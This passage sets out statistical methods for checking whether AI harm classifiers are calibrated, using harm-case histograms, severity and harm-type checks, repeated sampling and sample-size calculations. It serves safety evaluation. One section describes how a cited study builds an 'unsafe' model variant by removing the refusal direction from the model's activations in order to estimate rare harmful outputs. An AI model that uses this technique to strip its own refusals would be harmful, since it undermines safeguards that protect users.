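The implication for harm depends on how the analyst codes the labels. Suppose "harmful" is coded as 1 and "harmless" as 2. The cumulative probability is then p at "harmful" and 1 at "harmless". Only harmful outputs can have a cumulative probability of α or less, and they do when p is at most α. The actual share of such outputs is therefore N(α)/n, and the share implied by the forecasts is S(α)/n. Double PIT calibration is the harm-case comparison, with α in place of x.

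Resin and colleagues state that double PIT calibration is equivalent to ordinary calibration for yes-or-no outcomes, and prove this with the argument about intervals. As stated, the result can fail when the harm probability is exactly 1. If a classifier gives every output a probability of 1, F(Y) is 1 for both harmful and harmless outputs. Both shares are then zero for every α below 1, so the classifier passes even if no output is harmful. The harm-case comparison detects this error because it includes x = 1, where it compares the totals. The failure could matter if a system rounds high scores to 1.

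With the opposite coding, F(Y) is 1 for every harmful output and 1 − p for a harmless one. Yang points out that the highest values are then all equal to 1 and do not help to assess the model. That leaves only a comparison of harmless outputs, which is almost useless when harm is rare. In the three-group example, the ratios of harmless outputs found to harmless outputs predicted are 0.9996, 1 and 1.04, and the group with a ratio of 1.04 contains less than 1 per cent of the harmless outputs.

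The coding matters much less for the randomised PIT histogram, because swapping the labels only mirrors it. Strähl and Ziegel give the event the higher value, while Gneiting and Ranjan give it the lower one.

To correct the pile-up, Yang evaluates the forecast for those cases at a lower outcome. For a harmful output, the result is 1 minus the sum of all smaller harm probabilities divided by the number of outputs, which is the harm-case comparison reversed. Yang then plots these values together with those of the other cases. But at a harm rate of 0.001, the harmful cases would occupy only the last thousandth of the axis, so an analyst has to stretch that strip to full width to see anything in it.

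Double PIT calibration is not equivalent to calibration when there are three or more outcomes. Resin and colleagues construct three equally common forecasts that are double PIT calibrated, although one assigns a probability of 0.5 to the lowest outcome, which never occurs when that forecast is made, and another does the same for the highest.

### The harm-case histogram

The harm-case histogram displays the comparison with harmful cases only. It takes four steps:

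1. Sort all outputs by predicted probability, and let S be the sum of the probabilities.
2. Lay the outputs end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each one a width of p/S.
3. Place each harmful case at a random point within the stretch that belongs to outputs with the same probability.
4. Draw a histogram of these positions.

A harmful case's position is therefore the share of the total predicted probability that comes from cases with predictions at or below its own, with ties spread at random. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020) also orders ties at random in its calibration plots. If a classifier produces thousands of different probabilities, tied cases share only a short range of positions, so the random draw hardly matters.

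The height of a bar follows from the widths. Suppose that m outputs have prediction x and a true harm rate of q, and that T harmful cases occur in total. These outputs take up mx/S of the line and contribute mq/T of the harmful cases on average. The height is the second quantity divided by the first:

(mq/T) / (mx/S) = (q/x) / (T/S).

The numerator is the true frequency divided by the predicted one, and the denominator is the occurrence ratio. For the three groups, where the occurrence ratio is 1, the result is as follows:

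| Group | Share of the line | Share of harmful cases | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.54 | 3 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

In a histogram with ten bars of equal width, a calibrated classifier would have about 10 of the 100 harmful cases in each bar, give or take 3. Here the first two bars contain about 30 and 26, the third 10, the fourth about 8, and the other six between 4 and 5 each. In the ordinary PIT histogram of the same outputs, a bar of 10,000 was short by 2.2 values.

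A chi-square test measures the departure from a flat histogram. For each group, square the difference between the harmful cases found and expected, and divide by the number expected:

(54 − 18)²/18 + (18 − 18)²/18 + (28 − 64)²/64 = 72 + 0 + 20.25 = 92.25.

The expected counts for the three groups add up to the observed total, which leaves 2 degrees of freedom. If the classifier were calibrated, the probability of a value this large would be roughly 1 in 10²⁰.

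The histogram cannot detect an error that multiplies every probability by the same factor, because the occurrence ratio cancels it. Resin and colleagues give an example in which predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and the event always happens twice as often as predicted, yet the positions of the cases where it happens are still uniform. They prove that, when the predictions are continuous and below 1, double PIT calibration requires both uniform positions and matching totals. An analyst should therefore report the occurrence ratio next to the histogram.

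The occurrence ratio also affects how to read individual bars. Suppose group C's probability had been right, so that 64 of its outputs proved harmful. There would then be 136 harmful cases instead of 100, and the bar heights would be 2.2 for group A and 0.74 for groups B and C. Groups B and C would look overpredicted even though they are calibrated. Multiplying each height by the occurrence ratio, 1.36, restores the true ratios of 3, 1 and 1.

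### Cumulative plots

The number of bins is still a choice, and opposite errors can cancel within a bin. Yang avoids bins with an "ordered curve", made by sorting the cases and plotting the running total of outcomes against the running total of predictions, each divided by its final value. When the cases are sorted by predicted probability, the curve plots N(x)/T against S(x)/S. For the three groups, it passes through (0.18, 0.54) and (0.36, 0.72) and ends at (1, 1). The slopes of its three segments are the heights of the histogram's bars.

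The slope of the curve shows whether the predictions at each level are too high or too low. Yang reads a curve above the diagonal as a sign that the predictions are too low, which can mislead when some are too low and others too high. The curve in the example never falls below the diagonal, yet group C's predicted probability is more than twice the true rate.

Dividing by the final values also removes the occurrence ratio. Yang notes that this makes little difference for these regression models, because fitting them makes the two totals nearly equal. The totals are not guaranteed to be close when a harm classifier screens new outputs.

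The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest vertical gap between the curve and the diagonal, so it needs no bins. In the example, this gap is 0.36. With 100 harmful cases, a gap larger than about 0.13 would occur by chance in only 1 in 20 samples.

An operator can also sort cases by something other than the prediction, such as conversation length, and the R Project hosts software that draws the curve for any chosen ordering. A large gap when cases are sorted by length would suggest that the classifier should make better use of length. It would not prove miscalibration in the sense used so far, because a calibrated classifier's harm probabilities can be too low for long conversations and too high for short ones, as long as the errors balance among outputs with the same prediction.

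### What the check adds to a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram with suitable bins contains the same information. The factors of 3 and 2.3 on the logarithmic diagram correspond to the heights 3 and 0.44, since 0.44 is about 1/2.3. With the counts in each bin, an analyst could calculate the same chi-square value.

The harm-case histogram has the advantage of giving every expected harmful case the same width. Suppose the classifier had also given a probability of 0.00001 to another 20,000 outputs, and one of them proved harmful. The expected number of harmful cases is 0.2, so at least one would occur by chance 18 per cent of the time. On the logarithmic diagram, this group's point would lie a factor of 5 above the diagonal and look worse than group A's. In the histogram, the group would take up 0.2 per cent of the width, and its one harmful case would hardly change the first bar.

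The scale also determines the bins. Ten bars of equal width split the predicted harmful cases into ten equal parts. The boundaries depend only on the predictions and are set before anyone looks at the labels.

The harm-case comparison differs from an existing family of plots by the same change of scale. *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (2020) sorts cases by predicted probability and plots the running total of outcomes minus predictions, so the slope shows the size of the error. If every output takes up the same width, the line for the three groups climbs to 36 over the first 90 per cent of the axis, stays level for 9 per cent, and falls almost vertically to 0 in the last 1 per cent, which is group C. If width instead represents predicted harmful cases, the climb takes up 18 per cent of the axis and the fall takes up 64 per cent.

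Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) argue in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* that binned measures must trade statistical confidence against the ability to see how errors vary with the prediction, and that cumulative measures impose no such explicit trade-off. Cumulative plots can still miss errors that change direction over short ranges of predicted probability, because the running total then stays close to zero and, in a small sample, cannot be distinguished from chance.

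All versions of the check need the predicted probability of every output and a label for every harmful one, because any harmful output that reviewers miss will distort N(x). The predictions are easier to get than the labels. An operator can closely approximate S(x) by keeping a running sum of the probabilities in each of many narrow ranges, without storing the text or individual scores of harmless outputs. But if the system records scores only for the outputs it flags, the sums leave out the low predictions, and the operator can't find the error in group A.

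## Checks on graded severity and on repeated samples

With yes-or-no labels, every case where harm occurred has the same outcome, so there is nothing left to forecast. Outcomes can still differ among these cases if reviewers also grade severity or record the type of harm, or if a model answers the same prompt several times, since the number of harmful answers can vary.

### Severity in levels

Suppose a classifier forecasts severity on four levels, from 0 for harmless to 3 for the worst. It gives each output in one group probabilities of 0.98, 0.012, 0.006 and 0.002 for levels 0 to 3. The harm probability is the sum of the last three, 0.02. Dividing each of those three by 0.02 gives the severity forecast for harmful outputs: 60 per cent at level 1, 30 per cent at level 2 and 10 per cent at level 3. Reviewers then find 40 harmful cases in the group.

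| Level | Predicted share, given harm | Cases expected | Cases found | (Found − expected)² / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 24 | 12 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 12 | 16 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 4 | 12 | 16.0 |

The last column adds up to a chi-square value of about 23. If the forecast were right, a value this high would occur about once in 20,000 samples. (The standard chi-square table gives 1 in 117,000, but it is inaccurate when an expected count is as low as 4.) Harmful outputs are clearly more severe than the classifier predicted.

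A second classifier gives harm ten times the probability, with 0.80 for no harm and 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02 for the three severity levels. Given harm, its shares are again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so every number in the table stays the same. If the 40 cases came from 2,000 outputs, the first classifier's probabilities imply 40 harmful outputs and the second's imply 400. The occurrence ratio is therefore 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

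When forecasts differ between outputs, the expected number of harmful cases at level 3 is the sum of each harmful case's level-3 probability divided by its harm probability. Errors can cancel in this total. Suppose the predicted share at level 3 is 5 per cent for 20 harmful cases and 35 per cent for another 20, but the true share is 20 per cent for both groups. The expected total is 1 + 7 = 8 cases, and reviewers find about 4 + 4 = 8.

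Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, advise against relying on bar charts of totals. For ordered levels, they draw a reliability diagram for each cut between adjacent levels. In one of their examples, the bar charts for two models looked equally good, but the reliability diagrams showed that the probabilities from one model, which contained a programming error, were not extreme enough.

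Checking three levels of harm takes two diagrams, one for "level 2 or above" and one for "level 3", both drawn from harmful cases only. In the example with the cancelling errors, the second diagram would have points at (0.05, 0.20) and (0.35, 0.20). The diagrams would still miss the errors in the six forecasts that Resin and colleagues constructed, because they test only the probabilities of the top and bottom levels, and those forecasts are calibrated for both.

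### A PIT histogram for ordered levels

In the example with 40 cases, the conditioned forecast has a cumulative probability of 0.6 at level 1, 0.9 at level 2 and 1 at level 3. The randomised conditional PIT places each level-1 case at a random point between 0 and 0.6, each level-2 case between 0.6 and 0.9, and each level-3 case between 0.9 and 1. A ten-bar histogram of these points should have about 4 cases per bar, but the first six bars average 2, the next three average 5.3, and the last has 12.

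With so few cases, the random draw can noticeably change the heights of the bars. Each of the first six bars has about a one in nine chance of being empty and a one in eight chance of holding four or more cases.

Czado and others removed this noise in 2009 with a non-randomised PIT for counts. *Changing contribution of a shared neighbourhood pattern* (2026), a study of reported violence against women in Medellín, uses it to check predicted numbers of cases. Instead of placing a case at one point, the method spreads it evenly over its strip. If P(y) is the cumulative probability at the observed level y, the part of the case that lies below u is

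(u − P(y − 1)) / (P(y) − P(y − 1)),

with 0 for any u below the strip and 1 for any u above it. A level-1 case adds a sixth of a case to each of the first six bars, so those bars hold exactly 2 each.

The result looks smoother than the evidence justifies, because when all cases share one forecast, the ten bars have only three independent heights, which are the ratios of found to expected cases (0.5, 1.33 and 3). The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also doesn't apply, because it assumes separate random points.

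Gneiting and Ranjan's theorem about uniform PIT values applies within the harmful cases when the scale has two levels of harm, such as "mild" and "severe", but not when it has three or more. With two levels, the conditioned forecast is itself a yes-or-no forecast.

### Severity scales and the people who apply them

These checks use only the order of the severity levels. That suits harm because, as *AI Harmonics* (2025) points out, people may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss without agreeing on how much worse it is.

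But published scales grade different things. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, collected 82,256 ratings of eight models' responses to 726 adversarial prompts. Their scale runs from 1, "not at all harmful", to 5, severe and potentially irreversible harm, so it grades consequences. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) also grades the consequences of bad medical advice, using a World Health Organization scale that ends in death. The scale in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) instead grades how far a response advances the user's harmful aim. A response that fully helps with a petty scam could get the top grade on that scale and a low one on the others, so labels from one scale can't be used to check a forecast made for another.

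The threshold for harm also differs. The scale that Ford and colleagues used puts both refusals and harmless answers at level 1, and harm starts at level 2. In *From Constitutions to Control*, a level 2 response still does not endorse or act on the harmful request.

Ford and colleagues also fitted a model that gives a probability to each of the five levels, as these checks require. Such a model places each response on a line and cuts the line at four points. In the common logistic version, moving a response along the line multiplies its odds of exceeding every cut by the same factor. When harm is rare, this hardly changes each severity level's share of the harm probability. If the odds in the earlier example rise tenfold, the harm probability goes from 0.02 to 0.17, but the shares only change from 60, 30 and 10 per cent to 56, 32 and 12. A conditional check on a model like this therefore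 mostly tests where the cuts are.

Raters tend to agree less about severity than about whether something is harmful. Four annotators rated prompts for *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.63 for harmfulness and between 0.43 and 0.56 for aspects of severity. *PluriHarms* (2026) had 100 people rate 150 prompts and found more disagreement at intermediate-to-high levels of harm than at low ones.

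High overall agreement can be misleading. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Ford et al., 2025) reports an alpha of 0.80 across all responses in the first phase of the study. These responses include refusals, which are easy to rate and which a conditional check leaves out. For Pixtral 12B, the model that produced the most harm, alpha was 0.69, with disagreement above 20 per cent at the severe end of the scale.

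*MHSafeEval* (2026) uses a language model to grade the severity of harm in counselling dialogues from 1 to 5. Two experts checked 100 dialogues, but gave only yes-or-no verdicts. They agreed with the model 78 to 87 per cent of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. This comparison does not test whether the model can tell level 3 from level 5.

Even unbiased rating errors can make a correct forecast look wrong. Suppose 40 harmful cases are truly split 24, 12 and 4 across severity levels 1, 2 and 3, as predicted, but raters move a fifth of the cases at each level to a neighbouring level, with errors at level 2 split evenly between up and down. The average counts become 20.4, 15.2 and 4.4. With 40 cases, this adds about 1.4 to chi-square, which is too little to notice. With 400 cases, it adds about 14. Values above 6 are significant at the usual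 5 per cent level, so the correct forecast would usually fail the test.

### Types of harm

A classifier may also predict what type of harm an output contains. We can then check whether the predicted shares of fraud, harassment and self-harm among harmful cases match the actual shares.

A PIT histogram can't be used for this, because its shape depends on the order of the types, which is arbitrary. Suppose the predicted shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the observed shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The histogram then has heights of 0.6, 1 and 2, which on a severity scale would mean "worse than forecast". Swapping the last two types changes the heights to 0.6, 2 and 1, with a hump near the middle.

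Säilynoja and colleagues recommend a separate reliability diagram for each category against all the others. For harm types, the analyst keeps only the harmful cases, divides each type's predicted probability by the predicted probability of harm, and compares the result with how often the type occurred in those cases. Suppose the predicted share of fraud is 0.2 for 30 harmful cases and 0.6 for another 30, and reviewers find 12 cases of fraud in each group. The total of 24 matches the prediction of 6 + 18, but the diagram shows an observed share of 0.4 at both predicted shares. In a similar example of theirs, a bar chart of three categories revealed no problem, while the diagrams showed that the model was confusing two of them.

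The division requires a single forecast over mutually exclusive types. OpenAI's moderation scores don't provide this, because each category is a separate yes-or-no question. Suppose harassment and hate are the only two categories, and an output scores 0.02 for harassment and 0.01 for hate. The probability of any harm is then between 0.02, if all hate is also harassment, and 0.03, if the two never overlap. Given harm, the predicted chance of harassment is therefore between 67 and 100 per cent. An operator with scores like these can still check each category over all outputs.

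Some types of harm are also much harder to label than others. When the raters in *DisaBench* judged 525 prompt-response pairs, their agreement (kappa) was 0.09 for the category "pity" and 0.18 for "erasure". They disagreed on 143 pairs, and a fifth rater decided that 57 of these were harmful. The other 382 pairs contained about 67 harmful ones, so nearly half of the harmful cases depended on one person's judgment. A different fifth rater could have changed the mix of harm types even if the model and its classifier stayed the same.

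### Several responses to one prompt

Language models usually pick each word at random from a distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Suppose a classifier reads only the prompt and predicts that each response will be harmful with probability p. The model then answers the prompt m times. If p is right and the responses are independent, the number of harmful ones, K, follows a binomial distribution:

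P(K = k) = C(m, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ,

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of m.

Now keep only the prompts with at least one harmful response. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, and dividing by it gives the distribution of K without zero. The chance of two or more harmful responses is what remains after subtracting the chance of exactly one:

P(K ≥ 2, given K ≥ 1) = 1 − m p (1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − p)ᵐ).

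If at least one of ten responses is harmful, the probability that two or more are harmful is 4.5 per cent if p = 0.01 and 21 per cent if p = 0.05. So the check tests p, although it still uses only prompts where harm occurred. For a single response, p cancelled out. It remains here because the probability of two harmful responses is roughly proportional to p², while the probability of any harm is roughly proportional to p, so dividing the first by the second leaves one factor of p.

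The counts from 1 to m are ordered, so the PIT histogram for levels works here too. *Using ESPEN data for evidence-based control of neglected tropical diseases* applies the non-randomised version to the number of people infected with intestinal worms out of the number tested at each site, a count with the same structure as the number of harmful responses out of m. But with p = 0.01 and ten responses, the strip for "exactly one" covers the first 95.5 per cent of the axis, so only the far right of the histogram contains evidence about p.

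That evidence fades as harm becomes rarer. For small p, the numerator in the formula is close to mp(1 − (m − 1)p) and the denominator is close to mp(1 − (m − 1)p/2), so

P(K ≥ 2, given K ≥ 1) ≈ (m − 1)p/2.

In group A of the three-group example, the classifier predicted 0.0002 and the true rate was 0.0006. If every prompt in the group has that same true rate and gets ten responses, the expected share of repeat cases is 0.09 per cent under the prediction and 0.27 per cent under the true rate. Among 1,000 prompts with some harm, that is about 1 repeat case against 3, and collecting those 1,000 would take about 167,000 prompts. With 1,000 responses per prompt, the shares would be 10 and 27 per cent, which are much easier to tell apart.

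The conditional check, which uses only prompts with at least one harmful response, is mainly useful when the records leave out the other prompts. When those are available, it is better to use them too. Suppose a classifier predicts a harm probability of 0.01 for each of 400 prompts, the true rate is 0.02, and the model answers each prompt ten times. A simple count would find about 80 harmful responses where the classifier predicted 40, a difference of 6.4 standard deviations. The conditional check would find about 6.5 prompts with repeated harm where the predictions imply 3.3, a difference of only 1.8 standard deviations.

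### When prompts with the same prediction differ

The binomial calculation assumes that every prompt given p has a harm rate of p, but calibration for single responses requires only that the average be right. Suppose a classifier gives 0.01 to a group of prompts, of which a fifth have a true rate of 0.05 and the rest never produce harm. The average is 0.01, so the classifier is calibrated for single responses. But every prompt with a harmful response comes from that fifth, so 21 per cent of them have two or more, instead of the expected 4.5 per cent. Someone relying on the check would conclude that p should be 0.05.

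A more moderate spread has the same effect. If half of the prompts have a rate of 0.002 and half have 0.018, the share with repeated harm is 7.2 per cent. In general, for small rates, the share looks like that of a single rate equal to

average rate + variance of the rates / average rate.

The second term is never negative, so differences between prompts always make p look too low. An excess of repeated harm could therefore mean either that p is too low or that the prompts differ. If the total number of harmful responses over all prompts matches the prediction, the excess is evidence of differences between prompts. A shortage of repeated harm is better evidence that p is too high, because differences between prompts can't explain it.

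*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a harmful request commonly shifted the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The study had the language model Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, with no attempt to trick the model being tested. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully was 0.00000013 for the original request and 0.28 for the most dangerous of its 25 rewordings, though a typical rewording would have a smaller effect. A classifier that gives all versions of a request the same p would fail the binomial check even if its average were right.

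### Estimating a prompt's harm probability directly

An alternative is to measure each prompt's harm rate and compare it with p, without conditioning, but this takes many responses. Angell and colleagues first sampled 10,000 responses from each of five models to each of 313 harmful requests. An automated judge scored every response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, 1.6 per cent of the requests led to harm. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled responses, 74 per cent of the requests led to harm at least once.

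Their cheaper method is importance sampling. It draws responses from an unsafe version of the model and corrects for the fact that harm is more common there. Each harmful response x gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of responses:

estimated harm rate = (1/k) Σ h(x) × P_original(x) / P_unsafe(x),

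where h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one.

Suppose a prompt's harm rate is 0.0001 and the unsafe version of the model makes every harmful response 1,000 times as likely. Then 500 responses from the unsafe version contain about 50 harmful ones, each with a weight of 0.001, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001. If the 500 responses came from the original model instead, there would be a 95 per cent chance that none were harmful.

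In practice the weights vary, and a few large ones can dominate the sum. To limit this, the unsafe version has to stay close to the original model. Angell and colleagues create the unsafe version by partly removing the direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing. They can also blend the unsafe version's word probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after the first few words. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests, then use one unsafe version for all the requests.

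The estimates generally matched the brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to innocent questions, although the test used only 20 questions for each.

The evidence is weaker for the rarest harm. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 give a rate of 0.001, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018. The comparison with brute force also left out requests that produced no harm in 10,000 responses, including 82 per cent of all requests for Olmo-3-7B. An estimate such as 0.00000013 is far too small for 10,000 responses to confirm. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and any mistakes by the judge carry over into the estimates.

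Dorman and others (2026) also study rare responses to a fixed prompt, but their experiments measured the readability of children's stories. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompt instead and always take the model's most likely next word, so each prompt has one response. Their method raises a severity threshold in stages. At each stage, it keeps the prompts with the most severe responses and generates similar prompts whose responses also exceed the threshold. It then multiplies the shares of prompts that passed each stage. If a tenth of prompts pass each of three stages and 40 per cent of the last set reach the final threshold, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.4 = 0.0004.

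This method needs as few as 200 responses and no access to the model's weights. So far Eshra and colleagues have used it only to measure excessively long and repetitive output. They drew their prompts from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often such behaviour occurs in actual use.

Sampled responses could also provide a severity forecast, which yes-or-no classifiers lack. An evaluator would generate many responses to a prompt, grade the harmful ones, and use the grades as the forecast of severity given harm. Allen, Bhend and colleagues advise using conditional checks on an ensemble only when about ten or more of its members are expected to exceed the threshold. Expecting ten harmful responses requires 500 responses per prompt at a harm rate of 0.02, and 100,000 at a rate of 0.0001. Importance sampling could reduce these numbers, provided that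 the unsafe version's responses, once weighted, have the same mix of mild and severe harm as the original model's.

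## How many harmful cases a check needs

The precision of a check on harmful cases depends on how many harmful cases there are, and even millions of harmless outputs can't make up for having too few. With ten harmful cases, a check will often detect that a classifier's harm probabilities are wrong by a factor of three, but it will usually miss an error of a factor of 1.5. Both figures assume that reviewers found every harmful case and labelled it correctly. If they didn't, the resulting errors can be far larger than those due to chance.

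### Intervals, thresholds and noise

If harmful outputs are rare and occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The table gives the exact 95 per cent interval for the true average number of harmful cases in such a set of outputs.

| Harmful cases found | True average | Occurrence ratio, if as many were predicted | Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold | Noise of a bar, 5 bars | Noise of a bar, 10 bars |
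|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | – | – | – | – |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 0.32 to 2.33 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 0.48 to 1.84 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 | 0.61 to 1.54 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 37.1 to 65.9 | 0.74 to 1.32 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 0.81 to 1.22 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The third column applies when the classifier predicted exactly as many cases as reviewers found. Otherwise, the interval for the occurrence ratio is the interval for the true average divided by the predicted total. If reviewers find 20 harmful cases where the classifier predicted 10, the ratio's interval runs from 1.2 to 3.1, so the predicted total was too low.

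The Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold is the gap that chance alone exceeds in 1 sample in 20. It applies both to conditional PIT values and to positions in the harm-case histogram. With 10 cases, the threshold is so high that the values could pass the test even with nine of the ten below 0.5.

The last two columns give the standard deviation of a bar's height, which is √((m − 1)/n) for m bars and n cases. The height should average 1. With 10 cases and 10 bars, a bar has a 35 per cent chance of being empty even if the classifier is calibrated. With 100 cases and 10 bars, a typical bar is within 0.3 of its proper height, but in about a quarter of samples at least one bar will be off by more than 0.6.

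All of these figures are too optimistic when harmful outputs come in clusters. One user may send the same request repeatedly, or a trick for getting around a model's safeguards may spread online. If 100 harmful outputs come from 20 conversations, five from each, their total is only as precise as a count of 20 independent cases, and the right interval for the occurrence ratio is 0.61 to 1.54.

### When there are no harmful cases

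With a true average of λ harmful cases, the probability of finding none is e^−λ. This falls to 5 per cent when λ is 3.0, which gives the rule of three: if reviewers find no harm in n outputs, the harm rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Thirty thousand harmless outputs in a row therefore put the harm rate below 1 in 10,000. (The table's upper limit is 3.7 because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5 per cent for each side.)

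For a classifier, the sum of its predicted probabilities, S, takes the place of n. If reviewers find no harm, the occurrence ratio is below 3/S. With S at 30, this would mean that the probabilities were at least ten times too high. Finding no harm when S is 2 is only weak evidence that they are too high, since a calibrated classifier would produce that result 14 per cent of the time.

Finding no harm is most informative about outputs that the classifier considered safe. Suppose reviewers check 15,000 outputs that the classifier gave a harm probability of 0.0002 and find no harm. The upper limit on the harm rate is 3/15,000, or 0.0002, so the prediction was probably not too low, though it may have been much too high. The histograms are empty because, without harmful cases, there are no conditional PIT values or positions to plot.

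### The power of the harm-case comparison

Power is the probability that a test detects an error of a given size. By convention, researchers often plan for 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

To detect an error in the total alone, a check needs a predicted total of about 12 harmful cases if the classifier's probabilities are all too low by a factor of 2, which means finding about 24 cases. The predicted total must be about 40 if they are too low by a factor of 1.5, and about 210 for a factor of 1.2.

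The harm-case comparison also looks at where the harmful cases fall. For a chi-square test, the evidence that each case adds on average is

Σ (true share − predicted share)² / predicted share,

summed over the groups. With three groups, 80 per cent power requires a total of about 9.6. In the three-group example, the predicted shares of the harmful cases are 0.18, 0.18 and 0.64 and the true shares are 0.54, 0.18 and 0.28. Each case therefore adds 0.72 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.92, and the test needs about 10 harmful cases.

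Suppose outputs in group A were only 1.5 times as dangerous as predicted, so that 100 harmful cases split 27, 18 and 55 among the three groups. The shares are then off by 0.09 instead of 0.36. Because the evidence depends on the square of the error, detecting an error a quarter as large takes 16 times as many harmful cases, or about 170. Finding that many takes about 170,000 labelled outputs at the example's harm rate of 1 in 1,000, and 1.7 million at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

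Extra bars reduce the test's power. With ten equal bars instead of the three groups, the test needs about 18 harmful cases to detect the large error and 290 to detect the small one, because it has to allow for chance variation in all ten. An analyst with few harmful cases should use few bars and choose them before seeing the labels.

The same formula works for severity. Suppose a classifier predicts that harmful outputs will split 60, 30 and 10 per cent across three severity levels, and the true split is 50, 33 and 17. Each case adds 0.069, so detecting the error takes about 140 harmful cases.

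### Small counts and exact tests

The chi-square threshold is an approximation that can fail when the expected counts are small, but it works fairly well in this case, with ten cases in three groups. Ten cases can be divided among three groups in 66 ways. Adding up the probabilities of the divisions that exceed the usual threshold shows that the test raises a false alarm 4.4 per cent of the time and detects the large error 76 per cent of the time.

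The standard test for yes-or-no predictions, which Hosmer and Lemeshow proposed in 1980, does worse. It sorts the cases by predicted probability, usually into ten groups of equal size, and compares observed and expected events in each. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) explains that Hosmer and Lemeshow's simulations supported the chi-square approximation when every expected count was large enough. When harm is rare, some expected counts are too small to meet that condition.

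In a sample of 10,000 outputs with the proportions of the three-group example, the first nine bins of 1,000 all come from group A. If the classifier is calibrated, the expected number of harmful cases is 0.2 in each of these bins and 8.2 in the last. If one of the first nine bins contains two harmful outputs, it adds (2 − 0.2)²/0.2 = 16.2 to the test statistic, and the threshold for the whole test is 18.3. The test rejects this calibrated classifier about 13 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent.

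(The threshold of 18.3 allows for ten degrees of freedom. Statistical software often subtracts two, which is right for a model fitted to the same data but wrong for a classifier tested on new outputs.)

Simulation avoids the approximation. Each repetition labels every output harmful or not, using the classifier's probability for that output, and calculates the test statistic from these simulated labels. After 9,999 repetitions, the p-value is (k + 1)/10,000, where k is the number of simulated statistics at least as large as the real one. This method accounts for small counts and works for any statistic, including the largest gap in a cumulative plot. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) lists a family of tests that also find their thresholds by resampling, whereas Hosmer and Lemeshow's test and its relatives rely on the chi-square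 distribution.

*Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (Bröcker, 2022) gives a test that needs no bins. In the notation of the harm-case comparison, the test divides the largest absolute difference between N(x) and S(x) by √(Σ p(1 − p)), the chance variation of the total. If the classifier is calibrated, the differences behave like a random walk as x increases, and in a large sample the result exceeds 2.24 about 5 per cent of the time. In the three-group example the result is 36/9.8, or 3.7, and a value at least that large would occur by chance in about one in 2,000 samples.

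Bröcker's test also detects an error in the predicted total of harmful cases, unlike a test on the shape of the harm-case histogram, because its last difference is the total found minus the total predicted. The cases don't have to be independent. A forecaster who makes good use of all earlier outcomes leaves no pattern in the errors, and Bröcker derives the chance variation from that property. But each outcome has to be known before the next forecast, which is rarely true when reviewers label outputs days later.

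The test is less sensitive to errors among low probabilities. Its threshold is the same everywhere, about 22 cases in the example, although chance variation in group A is only about 4 cases. It would therefore need roughly 60 harmful cases to detect the error that the chi-square test detects with 10. However, Bröcker proves that with enough data the test will detect any departure from calibration, including errors that cancel out within an analyst's bins.

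### What clinical researchers recommend

Doctors use models that predict a patient's risk of events such as a heart attack, and researchers test these models on new patients. A common rule in that field is to include at least 100 patients who had the event, or at least 200 for a calibration curve, which is a smoothed reliability diagram. Researchers can test a model on thousands of patients and still have too few who had the event.

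Riley and others replaced the fixed rule in 2021 with formulas that start from the precision that the researcher wants. For the occurrence ratio, the number of cases needed is

n = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²),

where φ is the share of cases with the event and SE is the acceptable standard error of the ratio's logarithm. With a harm rate of 0.001 and a standard error of 0.1, n is 99,900, which includes about 100 harmful outputs. The resulting interval, about 0.82 to 1.22, matches the last row of the table.

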